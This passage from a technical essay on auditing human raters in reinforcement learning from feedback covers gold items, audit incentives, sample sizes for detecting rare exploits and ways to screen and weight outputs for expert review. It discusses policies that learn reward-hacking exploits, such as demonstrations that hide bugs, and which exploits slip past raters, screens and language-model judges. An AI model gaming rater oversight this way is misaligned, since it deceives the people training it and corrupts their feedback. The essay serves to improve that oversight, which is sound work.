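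The booking pair becomes a gold item. It resembles the live items because the same policy produced both in the same week from the same kinds of prompts. Raters therefore cannot recognise it by an outdated style, as they could have done with the gold items in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation project. It also tests for a mistake that raters are making now.

The way the developer selects items can make the gold set less like the live queue. If every new gold item were a pair on which a rater had been fooled, raters would soon learn to reject any program with a demonstration, and they would score well without testing anything. The gold set should therefore also include pairs that the rater judged correctly, and pairs in which the program with the demonstration is better. Even so, the developer can only use pairs whose answer the experts could settle, so the gold set will remain somewhat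 easier than the live queue.

New gold items also go stale, so each should be labelled with the checkpoint it came from and an expiry date. The right lifespan depends on how fast the policy changes. For example, a developer with a gold set of 100 could add 25 items a week and retire the 25 oldest, so that each is used for at most four weeks. The developer should retire an item sooner if so many raters have seen it that they may recognise it or share the answer. Under this schedule, 75 items stay the same from one week to the next. If scores fall on the new items but not on the shared ones, the likely reason is that the new items are harder, not that the raters have become worse. Retired items are worth keeping, because an exploit that disappears from one checkpoint may return in another.

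The larger difficulty is that the answers to audited items are less certain than those to classic gold items, which almost nobody would dispute. Audited items are useful because careful people get them wrong. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of such pairs. If two experts make mistakes independently, the verdicts they agree on are right about 99% of the time. But if half of each expert's mistakes come from pairs that would fool any expert, the figure falls to about 94%. A flawless rater would then have a 45% chance of being marked wrong on at least one of ten gold items.

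Skywork's data suggest that this concern is realistic. When people relabelled its gold pairs without language models, they matched the existing labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Careful labelling therefore does not always give the same result twice, though these figures do not show which label was wrong in each case. A developer should not dismiss anyone over a single audited item, and it should let raters contest an answer, because a rater who can produce a calendar on which A fails has found an error in the gold set.

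### What audits do to raters' incentives

Raters who know that an expert may check their work have a reason to take care. Let a be the probability that someone checks a given label, d the amount by which carelessness raises the chance that a checked label is found wrong, L the penalty for a wrong label, and c the value of the effort that carelessness saves. Care pays when

a × d × L > c

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives a condition of this kind for students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants check some of the grades. Suppose a rater who skips the tests saves two minutes, worth $1 at $30 an hour. A careful rater chooses the right answer 90% of the time and a guesser 50%, so d is 0.4. With a penalty of $50, the rater does better financially by being careful if the developer checks more than 5% of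 labels. At the 1% rate used above for comparisons without code, the penalty would have to exceed $250.

The condition is harder to meet when raters have a shortcut that is better than guessing. Gao and colleagues point out that a student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. If choosing the longer answer is right 75% of the time, d falls to 0.15 and the developer has to check more than 13% of labels for a $50 penalty to work. Paying raters to agree with one another would not solve this, because they could all choose the longer answer. Gao and colleagues prove that no general-purpose scheme based only on comparing people's reports can guarantee that honest effort is the most rewarding outcome for everyone. They also found that combining such a scheme with trusted checks takes at least as many checks as a simpler system, which rewards people for matching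 the trusted grade when there is one and pays a fixed amount otherwise. The simpler system often gave a stronger guarantee.

The chance of a check can also depend on what people report. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies checks whose probability varies with the grade a student gives and how many others gave the same one. A developer could likewise check raters more often when they choose the longer answer. As long as it records the probability of each check, it can still calculate the overall error rate.

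Gold items also count towards a, as long as raters cannot recognise them, and reusing one with another rater takes no expert time. A developer who only wants to deter carelessness should therefore rely mostly on gold items.

No audit rate can make effort worthwhile when an answer fools careful raters. On pairs like the booking programs, careful raters choose the right answer only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Effort lowers the chance of matching the expert, so d is −0.2, and no positive audit rate or penalty can satisfy the condition. The agreement formula in *How Humans Help LLMs* gives a similar result. If an expert picks the right program 95% of the time, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert in 32% of cases and a coin-flipper in 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider it unlikely that raters and experts would disagree on most comparisons. That is reasonable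 for a whole dataset, but an exploit can cause them to disagree on most comparisons involving one kind of answer.

If the developer penalised every overturned label, it would punish careful raters more than careless ones wherever an exploit is common. The developer should sort errors by cause before attaching consequences, and exempt raters who were fooled by an exploit, at least until it has told them about that exploit.

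### How close published projects come

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately lists remedies that an expert audit would combine: periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift, expert labels for fluent but wrong answers, and repeated data collection for policies whose outputs have become unusual. Actual projects have also used parts of the procedure.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives one of the fullest accounts of quality checks, covering those used for the Community Alignment dataset. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, but three of the four responses were instead about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Each person did ten training tasks, so most would have seen about one attention test. Someone guessing would pass a test a quarter of the time.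 The pass mark for each group of 500 was 85%, which a group could have reached with up to a fifth of its members guessing.

The organisers also asked annotators to explain their choices in writing, for every conversation turn in training and for 28% of annotations in the main phase. In training, auditors rated the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and a group could proceed only if at least 85% were medium or better. In the main phase, the organisers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be writing with AI.

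The auditors graded the explanations, not the choices. This was right for this project, because the instructions told people to follow their own opinions, but it meant the checks could not have caught someone who was fooled into making a bad choice. That person could still have given a good explanation, such as "B explains every step, and it worked when I ran it." The responses also came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a finished model, so the auditors didn't have to keep up with a changing policy.

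The Skywork project did refresh its gold set. It began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier dataset and went through eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on human-verified pairs. For every pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a pool of public data. For a pair it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs if p was 0.6 and one if p was 0.9. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs using similar human-verified examples as a guide, and the researchers added newly verified human labels to the gold set.

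This method directs effort to the reward model's weak points, but a pool of older public answers would not contain an exploit that a policy has just learned. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had tried sampling new answers to the prompts they collected, but gave up because it did not scale within their budget. They used their gold set to test reward models and guide language models, not to check raters, and it grew each round. The annotators, fewer than 20 people including some of the researchers, spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, which is closer to a rater's working time than to an unhurried expert review. They prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide, so the gold set favoured clear answers, as classic gold items do.

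The blind check in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, to see whether people saw the same improvement as GPT-4o, the language model that had graded the answers. People and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of 72 comparisons, excluding ties and unsure cases. However, the check did not test paid raters, and the researchers did not use its verdicts to train the reward model.

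None of these projects describes a full round in which experts re-judge raters' comparisons of outputs from a policy still in training and turn the results into new gold items. Ziegler and colleagues came close by comparing raters' choices with their own, but the 100 comparisons they analysed came from the starting model. Even so, expert review of raters is probably common. Liu, Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, call it the industry's usual method of quality control. The check they describe is on raters' effort, and they do not report how often any company's experts overturn its raters or how many of those errors come from exploits.

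## How many audits it takes to find a rare exploit

The number of comparisons a developer needs to send for expert review depends on how common the exploit is. A few are usually enough to find a common one. The OpenAI summariser that learned to copy did so in 71% of its Reddit summaries, so three summaries picked at random would have included a copied one 98% of the time. But if an exploit occurs in one comparison in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand will contain no example of it more than a third of the time.

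### The chance of at least one detection

Let p be the prevalence, the share of comparisons in which the exploit occurs, and s the sensitivity, the probability that an expert recognises the exploit when it is present. One random review uncovers the exploit with probability ps and fails to with probability 1 − ps. If the reviews are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − ps)^n, so

P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

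A 95% chance of detection means a 5% chance that every review misses the exploit, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is close to −ps when ps is small, so n ≈ 3/(ps). The table applies the exact formula to illustrative values.

| Prevalence | Reviews needed, s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
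| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

For safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures as the s = 1 column. A model that answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the number of reviews needed. This assumes that the expert has an independent chance s of catching the exploit each time it occurs, which may be wrong. Suppose every expert can see the same half of all exploits and none can see the rest. The average sensitivity is 0.5, but the visible exploits need only as many reviews as when s = 1, and experts will never find the others. In the booking example, an expert who tried only the easy overlap would miss the bug however many reviews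 they did.

For a fixed number of reviews, having a second expert check every comparison raises sensitivity but finds fewer exploits on average. If a fraction p of comparisons contain the exploit, and experts have a sensitivity of 0.5 and miss exploits independently, then 1,000 reviews of 1,000 different comparisons produce 500p detections on average. If two experts instead review each of 500 comparisons, their joint sensitivity rises to 0.75, but they produce only 375p detections.

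At the lowest prevalence in the table, the exploit would occur in about two of the 20,000 comparisons that raters judged in the hypothetical week. The formula gives 29,956 reviews, more than the week contains, because it describes the checkpoint, which could produce answers indefinitely. If the week contained exactly two cases, perfect experts would have to review about 15,500 comparisons to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Directing experts to suspicious outputs can reduce these numbers, but the simple formula then no longer applies.

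### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose experts review n random comparisons and find no exploits. Setting (1 − ps)^n to 5% and solving for p gives the highest prevalence reasonably compatible with that result. If experts catch every exploit they review, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If they catch only a fraction s, it is about 3/(ns). Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that did not appear in a trial.

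If 200 randomly chosen coding comparisons turned up no exploit, for example, the upper bound on prevalence would be 1.5% with perfect experts and 3% with a sensitivity of 0.5. If the prevalence were above the bound, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no exploit. This is different from a 95% chance that the prevalence is below the bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a report of zero events. In an expert audit, the sensitivity s measures that thoroughness, and a developer who has not measured s doesn't know the bound.

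A clean audit is also weak evidence for choosing between two low rates. Kaur compares the probability of the same result under each rate. In an illustrative audit of 299 comparisons, a clean result has a 5% chance if the prevalence is 1% and a 22% chance if it is 0.5%, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of 4.5. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.16. Even an audit with one hit can favour the lower rate. In 520 reviews, one would expect about five hits at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so exactly one hit favours 0.5% by a factor of nearly 7.

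In the blind comparison of 100 science answers in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewers from the research team recorded which answer they preferred and could add notes on odd features. They were not searching for exploits, and the paper reports their preferences but not how many exploits they saw, so it does not support any upper bound. If they had searched all 100 of the trained policy's answers for a particular exploit and found none, the bound would have been 2.95% with perfect sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.8, it would have been 3.7%, so an exploit in 3% of answers would still have been possible.

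A hundred examples were enough for the paper to test whether people also preferred the trained policy, because they chose it far more often than the base model. But another policy from the same project gives a reason to look for exploits. It was trained with a larger judge and received scores above 0.95 for all 32 answers in a saved sample. One answer from that policy repeated stray chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero.

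### From one hit to a pattern

An expert who finds one program whose demonstration hides a bug may reasonably record it as a bug. It takes several such programs to suggest that the policy has learned to hide bugs this way. Drug surveillance has a similar convention that at least three events are needed to raise a signal, according to *Safety and Tolerability of Mass Diethylcarbamazine and Albendazole Administration*.

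When ps is small, the number of detections approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = nps, and

P(fewer than three detections) = e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The probability of fewer than three detections falls to 5% when the expected number of detections, λ, is about 6.3. A 95% chance of at least three detections therefore requires about 6.3/(ps) reviews, where p is the exploit's prevalence and s is the probability that an expert detects it when it is present. If experts detect every instance, that is about 630 reviews at a prevalence of 1%, 6,300 at 0.1% and 63,000 at 0.01%. At 1% prevalence, an audit of 299 comparisons has a 95% chance of at least one detection but only a 58% chance of at least three.

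Someone also has to see the hits together. If three hits go at random to a team of five experts, there is a 48% chance that nobody sees more than one. Three experts would then each report an isolated bug, and only somebody who reads all their reasons could notice that the three programs have the same kind of misleading demonstration.

False alarms make patterns harder to find. Suppose that an exploit occurs in 0.1% of comparisons, that experts recognise it 80% of the time, and that they wrongly report it in 1% of the comparisons without it. Among 10,000 comparisons, 10 contain the exploit and the experts flag 8 of them. They also flag about 100 of the other 9,990. Only 8 of the 108 flags, or about 7%, are real. The general formula is

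Share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where f is the false alarm rate. For half of the flags to be real in this example, f would have to fall to 0.08%.

Sending every flag to a second expert helps a lot if the two experts make mistakes independently. With the same error rates, the second expert would confirm about 6.4 of the 8 real flags and 1 of the 100 false ones, so 86% of the confirmed flags would be real. This takes only 108 more reviews, but it lowers overall sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises the number of comparisons needed for one confirmed detection from about 3,700 to about 4,700. If the second expert also confirmed half of the false flags, only 11% of the confirmed flags would be real.

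False alarms are less likely for code, where a calendar that makes program B fail proves the error, than for persuasive prose, where an expert may mistake a confident style for an attempt to mislead. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 299 reviews produce about three false flags, so hardly any audit of that size would be clean without confirmation. The rule of three should therefore use confirmed findings and the sensitivity of the whole confirmation process.

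### Similar prompts count for less

All of these formulas assume independent reviews. But suppose a policy hides bugs always and only when a prompt asks for scheduling software, and 1% of prompts do. Experts who review one comparison from each of 300 randomly chosen prompts have a 95% chance of finding the exploit. If they review ten comparisons from each of 30 prompts, the chance falls to 26%, because nine of the ten reviews for each prompt repeat the first one's result.

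Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of reviews per group of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Every review counts in full if ρ is 0, while each group counts as a single observation if ρ is 1, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes. With ten reviews per group and a correlation of 0.1, DEFF is 1.9, so 300 reviews estimate an average about as precisely as 158 independent ones would.

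Kaur warns against putting this effective number into the exact formulas for zero findings, because the design effect corrects a variance and does not directly give the chance of a clean audit. A beta-binomial model gives that chance by drawing each group's exploit rate from a beta distribution. With 30 groups of ten, an average prevalence of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the model gives perfect experts a 12% chance of finding nothing. The formula for independent reviews gives 5%, and putting the effective number into it gives 20%.

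The simplest remedy is to draw no more than one comparison per prompt and to avoid near-identical prompts. Developers should also report what they counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users. The other audit in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has a similar structure, with 600 human decisions covering six criteria for each of 100 responses.

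More answers to the same prompt are useful for finding out how often that prompt produces a known behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the risk at deployment often comes mainly from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. If prompt i produces the behaviour with probability p_i, the chance that a set of n prompts produces it at least once is

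1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

They measured these probabilities on small sets of prompts and extrapolated from the ten highest to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten. But in most of these experiments they calculated the probability of a specific text or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. This method could help predict how far a known exploit will spread in use, but it can't be used to find an exploit that nobody has described. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples, so experts often could not measure these probabilities by auditing outputs.

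### Checking results as they arrive

Experts return verdicts over days, and a developer will want to stop early if the answer is clear. Stopping early does no harm if the only aim is to find one example, but it distorts estimates. Suppose the true prevalence is 1%, and the developer stops at the first hit and estimates prevalence as one divided by the number of reviews. These estimates will average about 4.7%, because an early hit produces a very high figure. Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. If the developer runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

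Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a test based on betting that remains valid whenever the developer stops. A simple version for exploits tests the hypothesis that experts confirm the exploit in at most a share q of comparisons. The share confirmed is ps, not p, so imperfect sensitivity still needs a correction. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth W of 1 and updates it after each random review:

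new W = W × (1 + λ(x − q))

Here x is 1 for a confirmed exploit and 0 otherwise. The developer must choose the bet λ, between 0 and 1/q, before seeing the result. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% error rate, the developer can reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

For example, with q = 1%, a bet of 2.02 suits a developer who wants to detect a true share of 3%. Each hit triples the wealth and each clean review reduces it by 2%. If the sixth hit comes at review 170, the wealth rises from about 8.6 to about 26, and the developer can conclude that the share exceeds 1%.

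The same method can show that an exploit is rare. To test the hypothesis that the share is at least 1%, the developer bets on clean reviews by replacing x − q with q − x. With the largest permitted bet, the wealth reaches 20 after 299 clean reviews, in line with the rule of three, but a single hit reduces it to zero. With a bet of 0.5, reaching 20 takes 601 clean reviews if there are no hits, but a hit adds only about 137 to the number needed.

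To get an interval instead of a yes or no, the developer runs such a test for every possible q and keeps the values that it has not rejected. The result is a confidence sequence. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, define it as a series of sets that all contain the true value, at every sample size, with a probability of at least 1 − α. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) includes a version for yes-or-no data that averages over many bets, so the developer need not pick one. After k hits in n reviews, one such average gives

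W(q) = B(1 + k, 99 + n − k) / [B(1, 99) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)]

where B is the beta function, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The interval consists of all q for which W(q) has stayed below 20. The numbers 1 and 99 suit shares of around 1%. The developer has to fix them before the audit, but a poor choice only makes the interval wider, not invalid.

After 300 clean reviews, this formula gives an upper bound of 1.45%, compared with 1% from the rule of three. After 10 hits in 1,000 reviews, it gives an interval of about 0.3% to 2.2%. An ordinary exact interval would be narrower, at 0.5% to 1.8%, but it is valid only if the developer had decided in advance to stop at 1,000. The formula's interval is wider because it remains valid whenever the developer stops. *RiLACS* (2021) describes how election auditors can use the same approach to check paper ballots against a reported result.

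### Existence, prevalence and growth

The number of reviews needed depends on what the developer wants to know. The table gives illustrative numbers, assuming that experts make no mistakes, reviews are independent and the sample size is fixed in advance.

| Question | Prevalence now 1% | Prevalence now 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exploit occur at all? (95% chance of one detection) | 299 | 2,995 |
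| How common is it? (95% interval of plus or minus half the prevalence) | about 1,500 | about 15,400 |
| Has it doubled to this level since the last checkpoint? (80% chance of noticing, with a one-sided 5% test) | about 3,700 from each checkpoint | about 37,100 from each checkpoint |

Medical researchers also need a larger sample to estimate how often a rare event happens than to see it once. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a study protocol, calculates that about 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an adverse reaction with an incidence of 0.079%. Its investigators plan to enrol 20,000 because they also want to estimate the incidence more precisely and find out what raises the risk.

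Language models can reduce the number of expert reviews needed to estimate prevalence. Gao, Hu and colleagues use models to judge every item, have people check a random sample drawn with known probabilities, and use the human labels to correct the models' errors. On Chatbot Arena data, their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An interval that wide is far too coarse for an exploit with a prevalence of 1%. The correction remains valid even if the model judges are poor, but poor judges save fewer human labels. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that a related correction can at best halve the number of human labels if the model being evaluated is at least as accurate as the judge. An exploit that fools the judge as well as the raters could eliminate almost all of the saving.

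Detecting growth in an exploit's prevalence takes the largest samples because the developer is comparing two uncertain estimates, one from each checkpoint. With 350 random reviews from each checkpoint, a developer could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if prevalence reached about 4%. Reviewing both checkpoints' answers to the same prompts can help because it removes some of the variation between prompts.

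Zhou and colleagues' test already uses this pairing to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. For an exploit, a prompt would score 1 if only the new checkpoint's answer contains it, −1 if only the old one's does, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets a tolerance, say half a percentage point, and tests whether the average score is above the tolerance, below its negative or between the two. Each test must reach a wealth of 40 instead of 20, because two of the possible rejections can be wrong at once. Tracking ten exploits together at an overall error rate of 5% would raise that threshold to 400.

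## Choosing which outputs the experts see

When an exploit occurs in one comparison in a thousand, an average of 999 out of every 1,000 randomly sampled comparisons that experts review won't contain it. A developer can avoid much of that work by using an easily computed signal to select comparisons where exploits are more likely. The signal can be quite inaccurate because experts still check every comparison it flags, but it must flag comparisons with exploits at a higher rate than those without.

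### What a screen saves

Take a prevalence of 0.1% and an automatic screen that flags 2% of comparisons, including 80% of those with the exploit. In a week of 20,000 comparisons, 20 contain the exploit. The screen flags 400, and 16 of these contain it, so the prevalence in the flagged pool is 4%. If experts recognise every exploit they see, 74 reviews from the pool give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 2,995 reviews from the whole week. The gain comes from the ratio

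prevalence in the pool / overall prevalence = share of exploits captured / share of comparisons flagged

which is 0.8/0.02, or 40. Experts with a sensitivity of 0.8 would need 93 reviews instead of 3,744.

Those 74 reviews provide no information about the 19,600 comparisons that the screen left out. Four of these contain an exploit, and experts would have to review more than half of the 19,600 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Missing these four hardly matters if they are of the same kind as the sixteen in the pool, since an expert who has seen the pattern there can describe it. But the 80% capture rate could be an average over two exploits, one that the screen always flags and one that it never flags, and no number of reviews in the pool would uncover the second. The developer therefore still needs to send experts some comparisons drawn at random from outside the pool.

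### Signals and their blind spots

Training pushes the policy towards answers with high reward scores, so answers with unusually high scores are an obvious choice for review. How well this works depends on the size of the lead the exploit earns. The misleading demonstration in the booking example earned a lead of 0.85. If the scores of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the top 2% of scores will include only about 5% of the answers with such a demonstration. At a prevalence of 0.1%, experts would still need about 1,160 reviews. If an exploit had a lead of 5, about two-thirds of its cases would be in the top 2%. Comparing each answer with others to the same prompt helps, because some prompts attract higher scores whatever the answer. But high scores won't reveal an exploit that only raises a wrong answer to the level of a right one, or one so common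 that its score no longer looks unusual.

Reviewing pairs that raters disagree on finds exploits that fool some people and not others. If three raters judge each pair and each picks the better answer 90% of the time, they will split on 27% of ordinary pairs. They will split on 63% of pairs with an exploit that fools seven raters in ten, so if that exploit is rare, it is about 2.3 times as common among split pairs as among all pairs. But an exploit that fools nearly everyone seldom causes a split, so reviewing split pairs will find it less often than reviewing pairs at random. Honest disagreement also causes splits on pairs that contain no exploit. Any two contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed about 73% of the time, and three raters who agreed that often would split on about 40% of all pairs.

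Reward models trained on different samples of the raters' choices can also disagree. They tend to disagree most on answers unlike their training data, which is where a new exploit would first appear. But once raters have approved the exploit many times, all the models will have learned the same mistake and will agree again. Skywork retrieves pairs similar to those its reward model got wrong. This method has a related weakness, because it needs verified pairs that already expose the error.

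The developer can look for what training has changed by comparing the current checkpoint with an older one, calculating how probable an answer is under each and flagging the answers whose probability has risen most. In OpenAI's summarisation project, this would probably have picked out the copied sentences, since the starting model copied much less. This method would miss an exploit that the starting model already used just as often. It would also flag many harmless changes, such as a new style of greeting, which could fill the pool. An exploit that doubles in frequency over ten checkpoints grows by only about 7% from one to the next, so the developer should compare the current checkpoint with a much older one as well as the previous one.

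The developer can also ask a language model to look for suspicious answers. This works well for exploits that somebody can describe to the model, such as programs whose demonstrations cover only easy cases, but the model's mistakes are systematic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording, answer order and gaps in the judge's knowledge, and warns that a judge's performance can be uneven across the material. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite evidence that models rate their own outputs too highly and prefer long answers and lists regardless of quality. A screening model closely related to the policy may therefore favor exactly the features that the policy has learned to add.

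Flagging the top 0.5% on each of the four signals would keep the pool at 2% or less and cover more kinds of exploit than any single signal. It would still miss an exploit that fools nearly every rater, gets an ordinary score, resembles older answers and passes a language model's review.

### Recovering the overall rate

The developer can correct for the extra flagged comparisons in the sample as it did for the extra coding comparisons in the weekly audit, by weighting each one according to π_i, the probability of selecting it. Let x_i be 1 if comparison i contains a confirmed exploit and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of comparisons in the week. The inverse-probability estimate, which statisticians also call the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, is

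Estimated prevalence = (1/N) × sum of x_i / π_i over the reviewed comparisons

A comparison with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times if experts review it and zero times if they don't, so it counts once on average. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its chance of selection therefore keeps the estimate unbiased even if the screen is poor, as long as every comparison had some chance of selection.

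An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any given week. Suppose the developer has 350 reviews and allocates 100 to the 400 flagged comparisons and 250 to the other 19,600. Each flagged review then counts for 4 comparisons and each of the others for 78.4. Experts will typically find four exploits among the flagged comparisons. In 95% of weeks they will find none of the four exploits that were not flagged, and the estimate will be about 16/20,000, or 0.08%. In the remaining weeks they will find one, which raises the estimate to 0.47% and accounts for 83% of it. The estimate averages the correct 0.1% over many weeks, but it is a little low in most weeks and almost five times too high in a few.

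The problem gets worse if the developer sets each comparison's selection probability from the screen's score without a lower limit. If a comparison selected with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contained an exploit, it would represent half the week's comparisons, and the estimated prevalence would jump to 50%. A minimum selection probability prevents this. Some analysts cap the weights afterwards instead, but that makes the estimate too low on average. In either case, the developer should report the results from inside and outside the pool separately. With no hits in 250 reviews outside the pool, prevalence there could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which an overall estimate of 0.08% would hide.

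### Dividing the reviews

The best way to divide reviews between the pool and the remaining comparisons depends on whether the developer wants to find exploits or measure them. For finding this exploit, the first reviews in the pool are by far the most valuable. One hundred give a 98% chance of finding at least one case, and about 157 give a 95% chance of finding at least three, which would suggest a pattern. Further reviews there mostly produce more examples of an exploit the experts already know about. Outside the pool, 250 reviews have only about a 5% chance of catching one of the four remaining cases, but they have a 95% chance of catching any exploit that the screen does not detect at all and that occurs in 1.2% of the comparisons there.

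To measure the overall rate as precisely as possible, the developer should make the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. In the example, this gives 77 reviews in the pool and 273 outside it. The estimate from these 350 reviews is about as precise as one from 1,100 reviews drawn at random from the whole week.

The best split depends on the capture rate, which the developer rarely knows. If the screen captured half of the exploits instead of 80%, the best split would be 43 and 307. The developer can estimate the rate by running the screen on old gold items that contain known exploits, but a screen designed around those exploits will catch a larger share of them than of new ones. A cautious developer should therefore assume a lower rate than the test result and move more of the reviews outside the pool.

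### Correcting a cheap judge

A language model can also help to measure a rate when the experts' sample is entirely random. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method in which a cheap judge labels everything and experts label a few items to correct its average. For rater errors, let f be 1 if the judge thinks the rater chose wrongly and Y be 1 if the expert does. The judge alone has seen N comparisons, and both have seen another n:

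Estimate = (average of f over the N) − (average of f − Y over the n)

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V(f − Y)/n + V(f)/N)

where V is the variance. Since N is usually large, the width depends mainly on how much the judge's verdicts differ from the experts'. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already used this formula for an average, under the name of the difference estimator, and they extend the approach to medians, regressions and other quantities.

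Suppose the judge flags rater errors in 12% of the 19,600 comparisons that only it reviewed. On 400 random comparisons that experts also review, the judge flags 52 errors and the experts find 32, with 24 in common. The judge's rate is 5 percentage points too high on these, so the corrected estimate is 7%. Its margin of error is 2.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the experts' own estimate of 8%. The judge and the experts disagree on 36 comparisons, more than the 32 errors the experts found, so the correction adds more noise than the extra data removes.

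Dorner and colleagues explain how to avoid this by averaging the corrected estimate with the experts' own figure, using the weights that minimize the variance. Here the corrected estimate should get a weight of about 43%. The combined result is 7.6% with a margin of 2.2 points, which is as precise as if the experts had reviewed about 560 comparisons instead of 400.

They also prove how much any unbiased correction of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

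1 / (1 − ρ²)

even if it labels an unlimited number of items. When the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the expert labels count for at most twice their number. To see why, consider a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge that is also right 90% of the time. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model. Even if it catches every one of the model's errors, it will raise an equal number of false alarms, and half of its flags will be wrong. In that case ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. The same reasoning applies when the judge assesses raters instead of a model, and in the example above the multiplier was 1.4.

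In practice the gain was often smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, the multiplier with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. The multiplier rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

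A high agreement rate does not guarantee a saving either, since for any rate from 50% to just under 100%, Dorner and colleagues show that there are cases in which the judge saves nothing. An uncorrected judge can also reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, 84% of which were right, to grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some of its errors fixed. The more errors they fixed, the worse the score became, because GPT-4 had often made the same mistakes. A developer who used such a judge to compare checkpoints could conclude that an improvement had made the policy worse.

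The limit of two does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. An expert who writes a slow but reliable booking program gives the developer a cheap judge that is far better than the policy at this task. For a rare exploit, however, most judges fall far short of the limit. The screen that flags 2% of comparisons and captures 80% of exploits has a ρ² of about 0.03, so using it to correct a uniform random sample would save only 3% of the expert reviews. Using the same screen to choose which comparisons the experts see made 350 reviews worth about 1,100. This gain does not contradict the limit, because the proof assumes that experts label a uniform random sample.

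### Estimating the rate of very rare outputs

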